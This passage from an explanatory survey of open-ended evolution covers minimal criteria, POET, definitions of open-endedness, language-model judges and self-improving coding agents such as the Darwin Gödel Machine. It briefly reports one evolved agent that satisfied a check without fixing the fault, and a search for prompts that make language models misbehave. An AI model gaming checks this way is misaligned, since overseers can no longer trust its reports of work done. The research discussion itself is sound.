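A minimal criterion does not rank candidates, even similar ones. Every candidate that meets it may reproduce, and exceeding it brings no further advantage. Suppose the six robots must walk 8 metres. All except D pass, whereas selection by distance kept only C and E. The difference grows over time because a ranking becomes more demanding as the population improves. In the next generation, a robot must walk 30 metres to become a parent under selection by distance, but still only 8 under the minimal criterion. The minimal criterion therefore lets a slow robot with an unusual gait keep reproducing until one of its offspring turns out to be useful.

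The designer's choice of pass mark determines how many stepping stones survive. With a pass mark of 1, 12 of the 16 strings in the four-bit trap function survive, including strings such as 0011 that selection by score would have driven the population away from. But strings with three ones score 0 and fail, and a lineage that changes one bit at a time must pass through one of them to reach 1111.

With a pass mark of 0, everything passes and the lineage wanders at random. Getting from 0000 to 1111 takes 21 changes on average. With 20 bits, the average is over a million, because nothing steers the lineage towards the goal. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) treat strictness as a factor that researchers should study in its own right.

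The other members of an evolving system can instead set the requirement for reproducing. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that navigate them. A network can reproduce only if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce only if at least one network solves it. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and routes through them, and the mazes became more complex. The method needed no behaviour descriptor or archive.

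Brant and Stanley compare their rule to nature, where the one constraint on an organism is to survive long enough to reproduce. The comparison leaves out competition, since an organism with ten surviving offspring will usually crowd out one with two. Tierra's programs became faster for that reason.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that once a network has solved a maze, nothing favours networks that solve it well. They add that existing networks must be able to solve any new maze. The algorithm immediately deletes a slightly harder maze that one of them could learn to solve with some practice, so mazes can become more complex only by drift.

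### Going round in circles

The older form of coevolution does reward success, by making two populations compete. For example, one population might contain programs that sort lists, and the other lists that are hard to sort. As the programs improve, the lists become harder to sort. Pagie and Mitchell compared this method with ordinary evolution on one problem. High-quality strategies emerged in 86 of 100 runs when the training cases also evolved, compared with 2 of 100 when they did not. The evolving cases had exploited the weaknesses of poor strategies, which removed those strategies from the population. Pagie and Mitchell also found evidence that the winning strategies could be less general, perhaps because a strategy has to handle only the cases it currently meets.

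Selection by contest can also cycle without making progress. Suppose a population plays rock, paper, scissors, and each generation consists of copies of whatever beats the previous one. Paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and then rock returns. Each generation always beats the one before it, so the record of wins looks like steady progress. A test against all earlier generations would show no progress, because each strategy beats one of the others, loses to one and draws with itself. Real strategies form longer and less obvious cycles, and a population that has lost the ability to beat an old opponent may have to evolve it again.

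Contests can also stop showing which programs are better. If every list defeats every program, the programs all have the same score, and selection among them becomes random. Researchers call this disengagement. The beginner at checkers has the same difficulty against a world-class opponent, except that here the search itself creates the opponent. In a third kind of failure, the two sides remain mediocre because selection favors no change in either.

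One remedy for disengagement is to make the opponents easier to beat. For example, if a list scored highest when it defeated three programs in four, some programs would still do better than others. *Caring versus Sharing* tested this kind of moderation in a simple matching game, where it kept the scores varied and prevented disengagement. Moderation could also make the search less likely to stop at a mediocre balance. But the designer then has to choose another threshold, for how difficult an opponent should be.

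### POET

Wang and colleagues wanted to combine the variety of coevolving mazes with pressure to improve. Their algorithm, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), maintains a set of obstacle courses and a neural network for each one. The network controls a simulated two-legged walker, which earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. The walker solves a course if it reaches the far end with at least 230 points. POET starts with a course of flat ground and then repeats three operations.

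It first makes new courses by mutation. A few numbers describe each course, including the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of its surface. A mutated copy of the flat course might have stumps up to 0.4 units high, and a mutated copy of that one might have stumps up to 0.6. A course can have offspring only once its walker scores 200 on it.

Most of these courses would be useless for training, so POET tests a copy of the parent course's walker on each. A course survives only if this walker scores between 50 and 300. Below that range the course is too hard to learn from, and above it there is too little left to learn. This minimal criterion is easier to meet than the one for mazes, because no walker needs to have solved the course yet. POET gives priority to the most novel surviving courses and removes the oldest ones when the set is full.

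The second operation trains each network on its own course. POET does this with an evolution strategy of the kind OpenAI used in 2017, though other training methods would also work.

Finally, POET tests whether a network from one course does better on another than the network already there, and if so, replaces that network with a copy of the better one. Wang and colleagues describe a walker that had learned to shuffle across flat ground without fully standing up. POET created a variant of its course with small stumps, where the shuffling walker kept stumbling. Over several hundred rounds, the network there learned to stand and jump. POET then copied it back to the flat course, where standing also worked better. After further training it scored 349, while the original shuffler scored 309 with the same amount of computation.

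Transfers like this were common. Across three runs, POET looked for a better network for a course roughly 19,000 times, and about half of those searches led to a replacement. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest category, though it had solved such courses in every run with transfers on.

### Could the walkers have learned without POET?

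Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new networks directly on each. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers went forward until they met an obstacle and then stood still, which avoided the penalty for falling. The score is deceptive in the strict sense, because attempting the jump lowers it until the walker can land.

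They also tried a hand-built curriculum, which started from flat ground and raised the stump height, gap width and roughness in small steps until it reached the target course. The walker moved to the next step whenever it scored 200. The curriculum often worked for the easiest of three categories of difficult course but consistently fell short in the two harder ones.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues picked targets that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course chosen in advance. They also gave the curriculum only as much training as POET had spent on the target's line of ancestors, leaving out the other courses in the run. The same problem affects the comparison between Picbreeder's skull and the automated search for it. The runs without transfers are better evidence, because Wang and colleagues used them to compare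 POET as a whole with a version of itself.

### Keeping the supply of courses going

After about 20,000 rounds, POET produced hardly any new courses that counted as meaningful challenges, because stumps, gaps and roughness can be combined in only so many ways. This problem is common, and Stanley and colleagues note in an essay for O'Reilly that even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms designed for variety soon exhaust whatever is new in their search space.

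*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacles with a small network of the kind that draws the pictures on Picbreeder. The network takes a position along the course and returns the height of the ground, so it can in principle produce any landscape. But POET could then no longer measure novelty by comparing stump heights.

POET describes a course by how it ranks the walkers. It runs every current and archived walker on the course, clips extreme scores, and replaces the scores with ranks spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose that walkers X, Y and Z come first, second and third on flat ground, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). If they finish in the same order on a gravel slope, the distance between the two courses is zero, however different they look. If high stumps reverse the order, the course gets (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and its distance from flat ground is √2, or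 about 1.4. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may be the best at stepping over stumps.

A course therefore counts as new if it rewards different abilities, and the designer no longer has to list the features that matter. On the old obstacle courses, this measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-made one to reach the same variety and difficulty. Wang and colleagues offset part of this increase by making transfers stricter. A newcomer now has to beat the best of the incumbent's last five scores, both before and after a little training, which filters out lucky runs. This change alone cut POET's computation by about 20%.

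The measure of progress was the number of courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET eventually solved. In Enhanced POET this number rose a little more slowly after 30,000 rounds but was still rising after 60,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Direct training and a hand-made curriculum again failed on most of the later courses, this time with a second training method as well.

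Wang and colleagues expect that even this version would eventually stop, because there must be a limit to what a two-legged walker can cross. The walkers also tended to specialise in particular courses, so a longer list of solved courses doesn't necessarily mean any one network has become more capable.

### From obstacle courses to general intelligence

POET belongs to a larger plan, set out in Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), to build an AI-generating algorithm that would learn by itself how to produce general AI. Clune contrasts this with the "manual AI approach", in which people do the designing. The plan has three pillars: finding good network architectures, finding good learning algorithms, and generating effective environments to learn in. POET attempts only the third, since it trains networks of a fixed design with a fixed method. Clune argues that either approach might reach general AI first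 and that both deserve research.

For this plan, the range of possible tasks matters more than the rule that selects among them. Wang and colleagues observed in 2019 that no amount of coevolution on a fixed task, such as winning at Go, will produce an intelligence that writes poetry or invents mathematics. The same is true of obstacle courses. POET's designers left the choice and order of courses to the algorithm, but they chose the walker's body, the kinds of terrain and the reward for moving forward, so nothing in POET could favour a walker for its ability to use language.

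Language models widen that range because they can write an environment as a program. By 2026, researchers had used them to coevolve agents and environments for urban driving, mazes and navigation, and the environments grew steadily more complex. To address forgetting, the researchers kept a mixture of agents rather than only the newest one, and chose the mixture to do as well as possible in its worst environment. In game theory, this is a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

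Suppose an old agent succeeds 90% of the time in an old environment and 20% in a new one, while a new agent succeeds 30% and 80% of the time. Keeping only the new agent means failing 70% of the time in the old environment. Using the old agent 42% of the time and the new one 58% gives a success rate of 55% in both. Mixing agents this way protects old skills, and in rock, paper, scissors it would settle on playing each move a third of the time instead of cycling through them. But it doesn't combine the skills in one agent. An agent that could recognise which environment it was in, and act accordingly, would succeed at least 80% of the time in both.

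The designer still influences the search through the instructions to the language model and the filter on the tasks it writes. Difficulty is a weak filter when almost any task is possible. A maze with one more dead end and a driving test with one more parked car can both be hard enough to pass the filter, and a model could produce millions of such tasks without an agent learning anything that carries over to another task.

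## What makes a search open-ended, and who decides what is interesting?

Once a language model can write almost any task as a program, the hard part is deciding which tasks are worth keeping. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and meaningful things without a fixed end point, as biological evolution and human technology appear to do. That description is too loose to test, because it leaves open what counts as new and who must find the results meaningful. Proposed definitions differ mainly on these two points.

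### Counting what lasts

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, measure innovation by persistence. They attach a counter to every component of an evolving system, such as a genotype or a family of species, and add one for each time step in which the component exists. Harmful innovations tend to disappear quickly, so a high count suggests that a component is useful. They then calculate three statistics:

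- Diversity, D, is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the average of their counters.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that fall within a chosen window, divided by D. The window leaves out components too young to have proved themselves and those too old to be new.

Suppose a population contains three genotypes that are 60, 30 and 6 steps old. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 32. If the window runs from 20 to 40, only the second genotype counts toward new activity, which is 30 ÷ 3 = 10.

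Some components last through luck, so Bedau and his co-authors run a "neutral shadow" of each simulation with random selection, like Polyworld's random runs. They count only activity above the shadow's level as adaptation.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All neutral shadows |
| 2, bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates |
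| 3, unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate and two other settings across their whole workable range and never saw class 3 behavior. The fossil record was the only system they placed in class 3. They represented it with one list of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 marine animal families.

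The comparison is uneven because the fossil record has no neutral shadow, so they took a family's presence in it as evidence that the family was well adapted. More fossils are also available from recent periods than from older ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. Their formal definition of "unbounded" requires growth at least in proportion to time, so diversity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded even though it would never stop rising.

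An artificial system called Geb later passed the test. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb as a world of 20 by 20 squares whose inhabitants have evolved neural networks and can turn, move, mate and kill. Reproduction does not depend on a score. Bedau's statistics place Geb in class 3. Channon then looked for faults in the test and found some, chiefly in how it uses the neutral shadow, but Geb passed his corrected version too. He also reports that Stout and Spector tried and failed to get deliberately unlifelike systems into class 3. They found that simple fitness functions seem to force a trade-off between producing innovations and keeping them.

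So the test is hard to fool, but it measures something far from intelligence. Geb's networks can have no more than 20 nodes. The statistics record how long components last, regardless of what they do, and someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a component. Bedau and colleagues call this the emergence problem, because counters attached to genotypes don't directly register the appearance of a new kind of thing. They expect a big enough change would usually show up indirectly, as the first multicellular organisms would in a count of cell types.

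### Variations and new kinds

The number of innovations can keep rising even if every one is a variation on the same theme. Taylor therefore classifies novelties by how much an observer would have to revise their description of the system. In a world of simulated creatures, one with longer limbs than any before it is an exploratory novelty, because the observer only has to change a number in the description. Walking on legs is an expansive novelty if creatures had only slithered before, because the description has to change but the concept of moving over ground still applies. Flight is a transformational novelty because it needs a new concept. A system that keeps producing one of these kinds of novelty has the corresponding kind of open-endedness.

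Taylor argues that the usual evolutionary remedies for stagnation, such as coevolution, changing environments and mutation that itself evolves, produce only exploratory open-endedness. They keep a population moving through a space of possibilities without enlarging the space. Enlarging it depends on what organisms and their world are made of. A physical structure has mechanical, chemical and electrical properties, so one that evolved for its strength may also conduct a signal. Most simulated parts have only the properties a programmer gave them. Taylor suggests that software could draw on outside resources. For example, stock-trading agents could discover new sources of data on the internet.

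By this account, POET's obstacle courses were exploratory, however hard they became. That may still be a substantial achievement, since Taylor points out that a fixed space can hold more possibilities than evolution could visit in the lifetime of the universe. But evolving mathematicians from walkers would require transformational open-endedness.

### Novel and learnable

Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a definition that doesn't require evolution at all. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system produces a sequence of artefacts, which can be anything from pictures to game strategies. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel if

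for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, an even less predictable artefact would always come later. The second means that seeing more of the sequence always helps the observer predict what follows. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions.

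A trivial program shows how much depends on the observer. Suppose it prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the observer always expects the latest number to be repeated forever. The errors are:

| Numbers seen | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th | Error on the 7th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The errors grow along every row, so the program is novel, and shrink down every column, so it is learnable. Counting is therefore open-ended to this observer. An observer who has noticed the rule makes no errors and finds no novelty. The novelty condition sets no minimum for the increase, so errors that rose from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 would satisfy it.

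### Four systems under the definition

A method that rewards only difference might keep rewarding random noise on a television screen, because the picture is never the same twice. The noise is not open-ended under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, because every picture comes from the same distribution. An observer can learn that distribution, but later pictures are on average no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the sequence is no longer learnable, because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next.

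AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended if the observer is an expert. The artefacts are the successive strategies it reaches by playing against itself. It chooses moves that professionals would rarely make, and people who study its play improve their results against it, but it then finds strategies that beat them again. It would not count as open-ended for a perfect player, who would find nothing new in it, or for an average player, who would eventually stop learning from it because its style becomes too strange to copy. An open-ended system can also miss strategies in its own domain. Researchers have found some that beat versions of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

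POET counts as open-ended for a while, because its mutations keep creating courses that are hard to predict, and each mutation is small enough that a course's ancestors are a good guide to it. Hughes and colleagues describe such systems as open-ended up to a time horizon. They give a measured horizon for AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

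A language model trained once on a fixed collection of text fails to meet the definition, for much the same reason as the noise. An observer who could model the training data would eventually have nothing left to learn. The model may still seem open-ended to people, who can't remember that much text. Hughes and colleagues admit that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when the model works from a changing context with some outside check on its ideas. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts essentially the same definition and places self-modifying agents and language models with memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones.

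### What the observer changes

Even if the definition includes an observer, experiments can address whether a system is open-ended once that observer is fixed, for instance by asking people to predict the system's next products. The other definitions include an observer too. A person chooses the components for Bedau's statistics, and a person supplies the description that novelties are compared with in Taylor's categories.

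The observer's measure of error also determines what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers and tries to predict the methods but ignores the font. They also require the observer to choose the measure without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artefacts, invent better ones, and credit the system with them.

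A system remains open-ended for people only while they can learn from it, which is awkward for anyone trying to evolve intelligence. If its products became too advanced to follow, it would stop being open-ended for human observers even if its progress were speeding up. Hughes and colleagues accept this. They think superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it, and that a system worth building must keep its products understandable to its observers. This is a reasonable requirement for safety, but as a measure of progress it has the same weakness that human judgement has in later generations.

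One option would be to let an ideal observer decide what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simple ones. Like AIXI, this method can't run on any computer.

The definition also applies to a whole sequence, while a search has to choose its next parents at each step. Stanley's essay *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019) calls formalising open-endedness as an algorithmic process a grand challenge. Hughes and colleagues propose a "proxy observer", a part of the system that steers it towards things the real observer would find novel and learnable. Earlier systems used simple statistics for this, such as prediction error. An AI model trained on human writing can apply something closer to human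 taste.

### Asking a model what is interesting

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune published in 2023, stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". It chooses training tasks for an agent with two filters. The first is learning progress, meaning how quickly the agent's success at a task is changing. Like POET's difficulty filter, this excludes tasks that are too easy or too hard but lets through trivial variants. To exclude those too, the second filter uses a language model, which is given what the agent can already do and selects which of the other tasks would be interesting. In the experiments, agents trained on tasks chosen with both filters did better than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

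OMNI still selects from tasks that somebody has defined. OMNI-EPIC, published by Maxence Faldor and others in 2024, extends it by having a language model write code for new tasks, including the simulated world and the test of success. The model receives an archive of earlier tasks as input, and a further check rejects new tasks that aren't interestingly different. The archive resembles the one in novelty search, except that a model's assessment of what is interesting replaces the distance between behaviour descriptors.

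Quality diversity through AI feedback (2023), by Herbie Bradley and others, applies the same idea to writing. It follows the MAP-Elites procedure, but uses language models instead of formulas to produce variants of a text, rate their quality, and assign each one to a cell of the grid, for example by whether a story ends happily or sadly. The method filled more of the grid with good texts than comparison methods that didn't search for diversity. In 2024 Mikayel Samvelyan and others used a similar search to find many different prompts that make language models misbehave.

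ASAL (2024), by Akarsh Kumar and others, searches for interesting artificial worlds instead of interesting inhabitants. It runs simulations such as cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and uses a vision-language model to turn pictures of them into lists of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. To look for open-endedness, ASAL favours simulations that keep producing pictures unlike all their earlier ones. This is novelty search with a descriptor learned from human images and captions. The noisy television problem should affect it less than it would affect a comparison of pixels, because such a model gives similar lists to different screens of static. But ASAL tests only for novelty, so a simulation could score well without its later states building on its earlier ones.

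### TerraLingua

In all four systems, the model's judgments affect what the search does next. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, uses such judgments only to study the results. Twenty agents, each controlled by a language model, start on a grid where they must find food to stay alive. They live for at most 100 time steps and can pass on their personality traits, with mutations, to offspring. They can also leave written notes, called artefacts, which other agents may read, edit or destroy. Nothing rewards the agents for novelty, and the language model never changes, so anything that accumulates must do so in the notes.

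A separate set of models, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the records afterwards. It scores each artefact's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything written earlier in the run, and averages five such scores. It also works out which earlier artefacts influenced each new one, which gives a family tree. Complexity comes from four measures of the text itself, including how rare its words are and how well it compresses. The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps:

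| Version of the world | Average survival (steps) | Artefacts per agent | Highly novel artefacts | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plenty of food, longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Agents can't see artefacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote nearly twice as much as those in the basic world but neglected to eat or reproduce, so their population died out after 108 steps. Since no agent could live beyond 100 steps, there was hardly a second generation.

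The share of artefacts that were highly novel was five times as high with plentiful food as in the basic world. But the longest line of descent averaged only 102 artefacts, compared with 175 in the basic world, and *TerraLingua* concludes that much of the novelty was noise that nobody built on. It argues that novelty is evidence of open-endedness only alongside persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity. This is close to requiring that artefacts be learnable as well as novel.

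The principle is sound, but these numbers support it only weakly. The basic populations survived four times as long, so their lineages had more time to grow. Per time step, lineages in the populations with plentiful food grew more than twice as fast. The shares of highly novel artefacts may also depend on very few cases. If twenty agents each write about ten artefacts, five runs produce roughly 1,000, and 0.19% of that is about two. The most complex artefacts came from the populations that died out first, so their complexity can't be the result of long accumulation. Agents that can't see artefacts can't build on them, so the short lineages in that version mainly confirm that the measure works.

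The scores also measure novelty within a run, and in one run the first note, "Hello, I'm alive!", received the maximum of 5. Later notes in the basic world included orders to report to a command hub and manifestos against such orders. These were new to the population, but the agents' language model had learned from much human writing about commands and freedom. Relative to what people already know, these notes are exploratory in Taylor's sense.

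### Borrowed taste

AI judges can evaluate more work than people can. A run of TerraLingua can generate thousands of artefacts, and the observer scored them all, whereas a person breeding pictures tires after a few hundred. AI judges can also respond to qualities that nobody has managed to put into a formula, which novelty search and POET's difficulty filter could not do. Hughes and colleagues think it helps that the judges' taste comes from humans, because it narrows an enormous space to the small part that people might care about. Nearly all possible tasks are pointless, and human writing contains a long record of which ones proved fruitful.

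The objection is that a record of past interests is a poor guide to what nobody has valued yet. By definition, existing concepts don't cover a transformational novelty, so an AI judge might dismiss it as noise or classify it as the nearest familiar idea. People do the same, but they differ from each other and change their minds, as Picbreeder's users did. If many searches relied on the same few models, they could all neglect the same stepping stones.

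A judge that never learns also differs from the observer that Hughes and colleagues describe, which updates after each artefact. TerraLingua's observer and OMNI-EPIC partly solve this by putting the archive in the model's prompt, but this works only while the archive fits and the model can interpret it.

Like the language models that Gao and colleagues optimised against a reward model, a search that selects by a fixed model's judgements for many generations may exploit that model's errors and end up with whatever it overrates. OMNI is less exposed to this than most, because the language model judges the task and the agent has to succeed at it in the environment. Quality diversity through AI feedback is more exposed, because language models write, rate and sort the texts. TerraLingua keeps the judge outside the loop, which removes the pressure towards outputs it overrates but also prevents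 its judgements from guiding the search.

Researchers could test whether a judge's interest predicts what evolves later. TerraLingua's records contain both a novelty score and a family tree for its artefacts, so they could be used to check whether the artefacts that the observer rated highly had more descendants, or more complex ones. On Picbreeder, people's ratings only partly predicted the value of a picture's descendants.

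## What do today's self-improving AI systems select for?

Most of the self-improving AI systems of 2025 and 2026 rewrite the software around a language model and choose which versions to develop further largely by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks. Researchers have evolved programs for decades, but evolving software like this became possible only when language models began to supply the mutations.

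### From random mutation to sensible edits

A small change to one weight in a neural network usually changes its behaviour only slightly, but a random change to a line of code often breaks the program. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced random mutation with a language model trained on edits that programmers had made to files on GitHub. The model receives a program and a short message, such as "Small change to make_walker function", and predicts the edit that a programmer would describe that way.

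"Evolution through Large Models" compares random mutation with a language model's edits on a program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The program was given up to five faults, first by misnaming the four variables one at a time and then by changing the divisor to three. A single mutation had to repair them all. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of faults, and it never repaired all five in 100,000 attempts, while the language model sometimes did. If a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of repairing any one fault, its chance of repairing five independent faults at once is 1 in 10 billion. A model that has learned how programmers correct names can make several related changes together.

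The researchers then combined the model with MAP-Elites to evolve programs that build simulated walking robots. The search started from one mediocre hand-written example and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the model had not seen robots of this kind in training.

Language models don't mutate programs blindly, which saves a search from testing vast numbers of broken ones. The model also influences the outcome in a way that no fitness criterion controls, because selection can't favour an edit that the model never produces. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of how such searches converge, describes mutation by language models as more guided than conventional mutation but only "potentially more effective".

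AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to evolve programs for problems whose answers another program can score. One such problem is finding the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. A short program can count the spheres and check for overlaps, so the score measures exactly what the researchers want. Nobody has a comparable score for how good an AI agent is or how good it is at improving itself.

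### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* proposes a theoretical system, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that gives the model its instructions and tools and decides when to call it. Only the harness evolves, while the model's weights stay frozen. The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

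1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The chance of being chosen rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents face another 140.
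5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The last step is a minimal criterion, since a child with a poor score can still enter the archive. The score affects which agents the search chooses as parents, but it isn't the only factor. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.30, so the search is three times as likely to choose the second agent.

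Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to resolve reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot asks them to write code in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents' changes included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, replacing a specific piece of text, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

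Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which each agent modified the latest working version of itself. It did worse on both benchmarks, because one bad change made later improvements harder. This shows that being able to return to earlier agents is useful. It is weaker evidence that low-scoring stepping stones matter, because the version without the archive built on its newest working agent regardless of its score.

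In another comparison, the first agent made all the modifications, so the agent doing the modifying could not improve. Progress in the modified agents soon tapered off. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that better coding agents also make better changes to themselves, which is the main assumption behind their criterion.

Some of the improvement carried over to models and benchmarks the search had not used. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The system can also optimize for the wrong proxy, as when one variant satisfied a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

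### Do good agents have good descendants?

A high score is useful in a parent only if it predicts what the parent's descendants will achieve. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues measured how well scores predict this. For each agent in the finished family trees of several searches, they compared the measure that had guided the search with the best score among the agent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA, that measure was based on the agent's own performance.

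On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the Darwin Gödel Machine agents' own scores and how well their best descendants did was 0.29. The agents' scores therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in their best descendants' performance. Picbreeder's ratings had a similar weakness.

Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. For an agent a, their estimate is

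tasks passed by the whole clade of a / tasks attempted by the whole clade of a

Suppose agent X passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 6 of 20 each, while agent Y passes only 8 but its children pass 11 and 14. X's own score is higher, 60% against 40%. But X's clade (X and its descendants) has passed 24 of 60 tasks, or 40%, and Y's has passed 33, or 55%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to breed from Y. For each agent, it draws a random value from the range of success rates that its clade's results so far make plausible, then breeds from the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its agent can still be chosen even if the clade's record is worse.

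The system also decides after each task whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so an agent that fails its first few tasks doesn't use up a whole round of testing.

| System | Correlation with best descendant (SWE-bench) | Correlation (Polyglot) | Final score (SWE-bench, 60 tasks) | Final score (Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
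| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

All three systems started from the same agent, which scored 40% on SWE-bench and 20.3% on Polyglot. A clade's record naturally resembles its members' results, so Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant when calculating the correlations for their own system. The final scores are less convincing, because their system solved only two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference in computation is clearer, at 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231.

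In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks that appear in a related benchmark but not in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. The leading agent designed by people, using the same language model, solved one task fewer (39.6%).

This method gives parents credit for their descendants' results, but those results are still scores on the same benchmark. It selects for agents whose descendants score well, which is an improvement only if the benchmark is good. A new agent also has no descendants, so at first it can be judged only by its own score.

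*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rates improvers by contest instead. It evolves programs for three geometry problems, including the kissing number, alongside a second population of "optimizers", which are instructions that tell a language model how to improve those programs. Comparing optimizers by how much they raise a score would be unfair, because crude early programs are easier to improve than refined later ones. *Escher-Loop* therefore gives several optimizers the same programs and updates their Elo ratings based on which produce the best results. Highly rated optimizers are used more often, and they also rewrite other optimizers.

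With the same computing budget, Escher-Loop reached a higher peak on all three problems than OpenEvolve, an open-source reproduction of AlphaEvolve with a fixed optimizer. But the best evolved optimizer, frozen and used alone, did worse than the handmade optimizer on one problem. So an optimizer's rating was a better guide to how useful it was alongside the current population than to its general skill.

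### Rewriting the method of improvement

Selecting agents by their coding scores makes some sense when they improve themselves by writing code. Selecting them by scores on other tasks makes less sense, because an agent that became better at poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own program. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to decide what each agent should try to improve.

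*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that procedure. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does the task and another that modifies agents, and the second part can rewrite both. The researchers kept the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine and tested the new system on four kinds of work.

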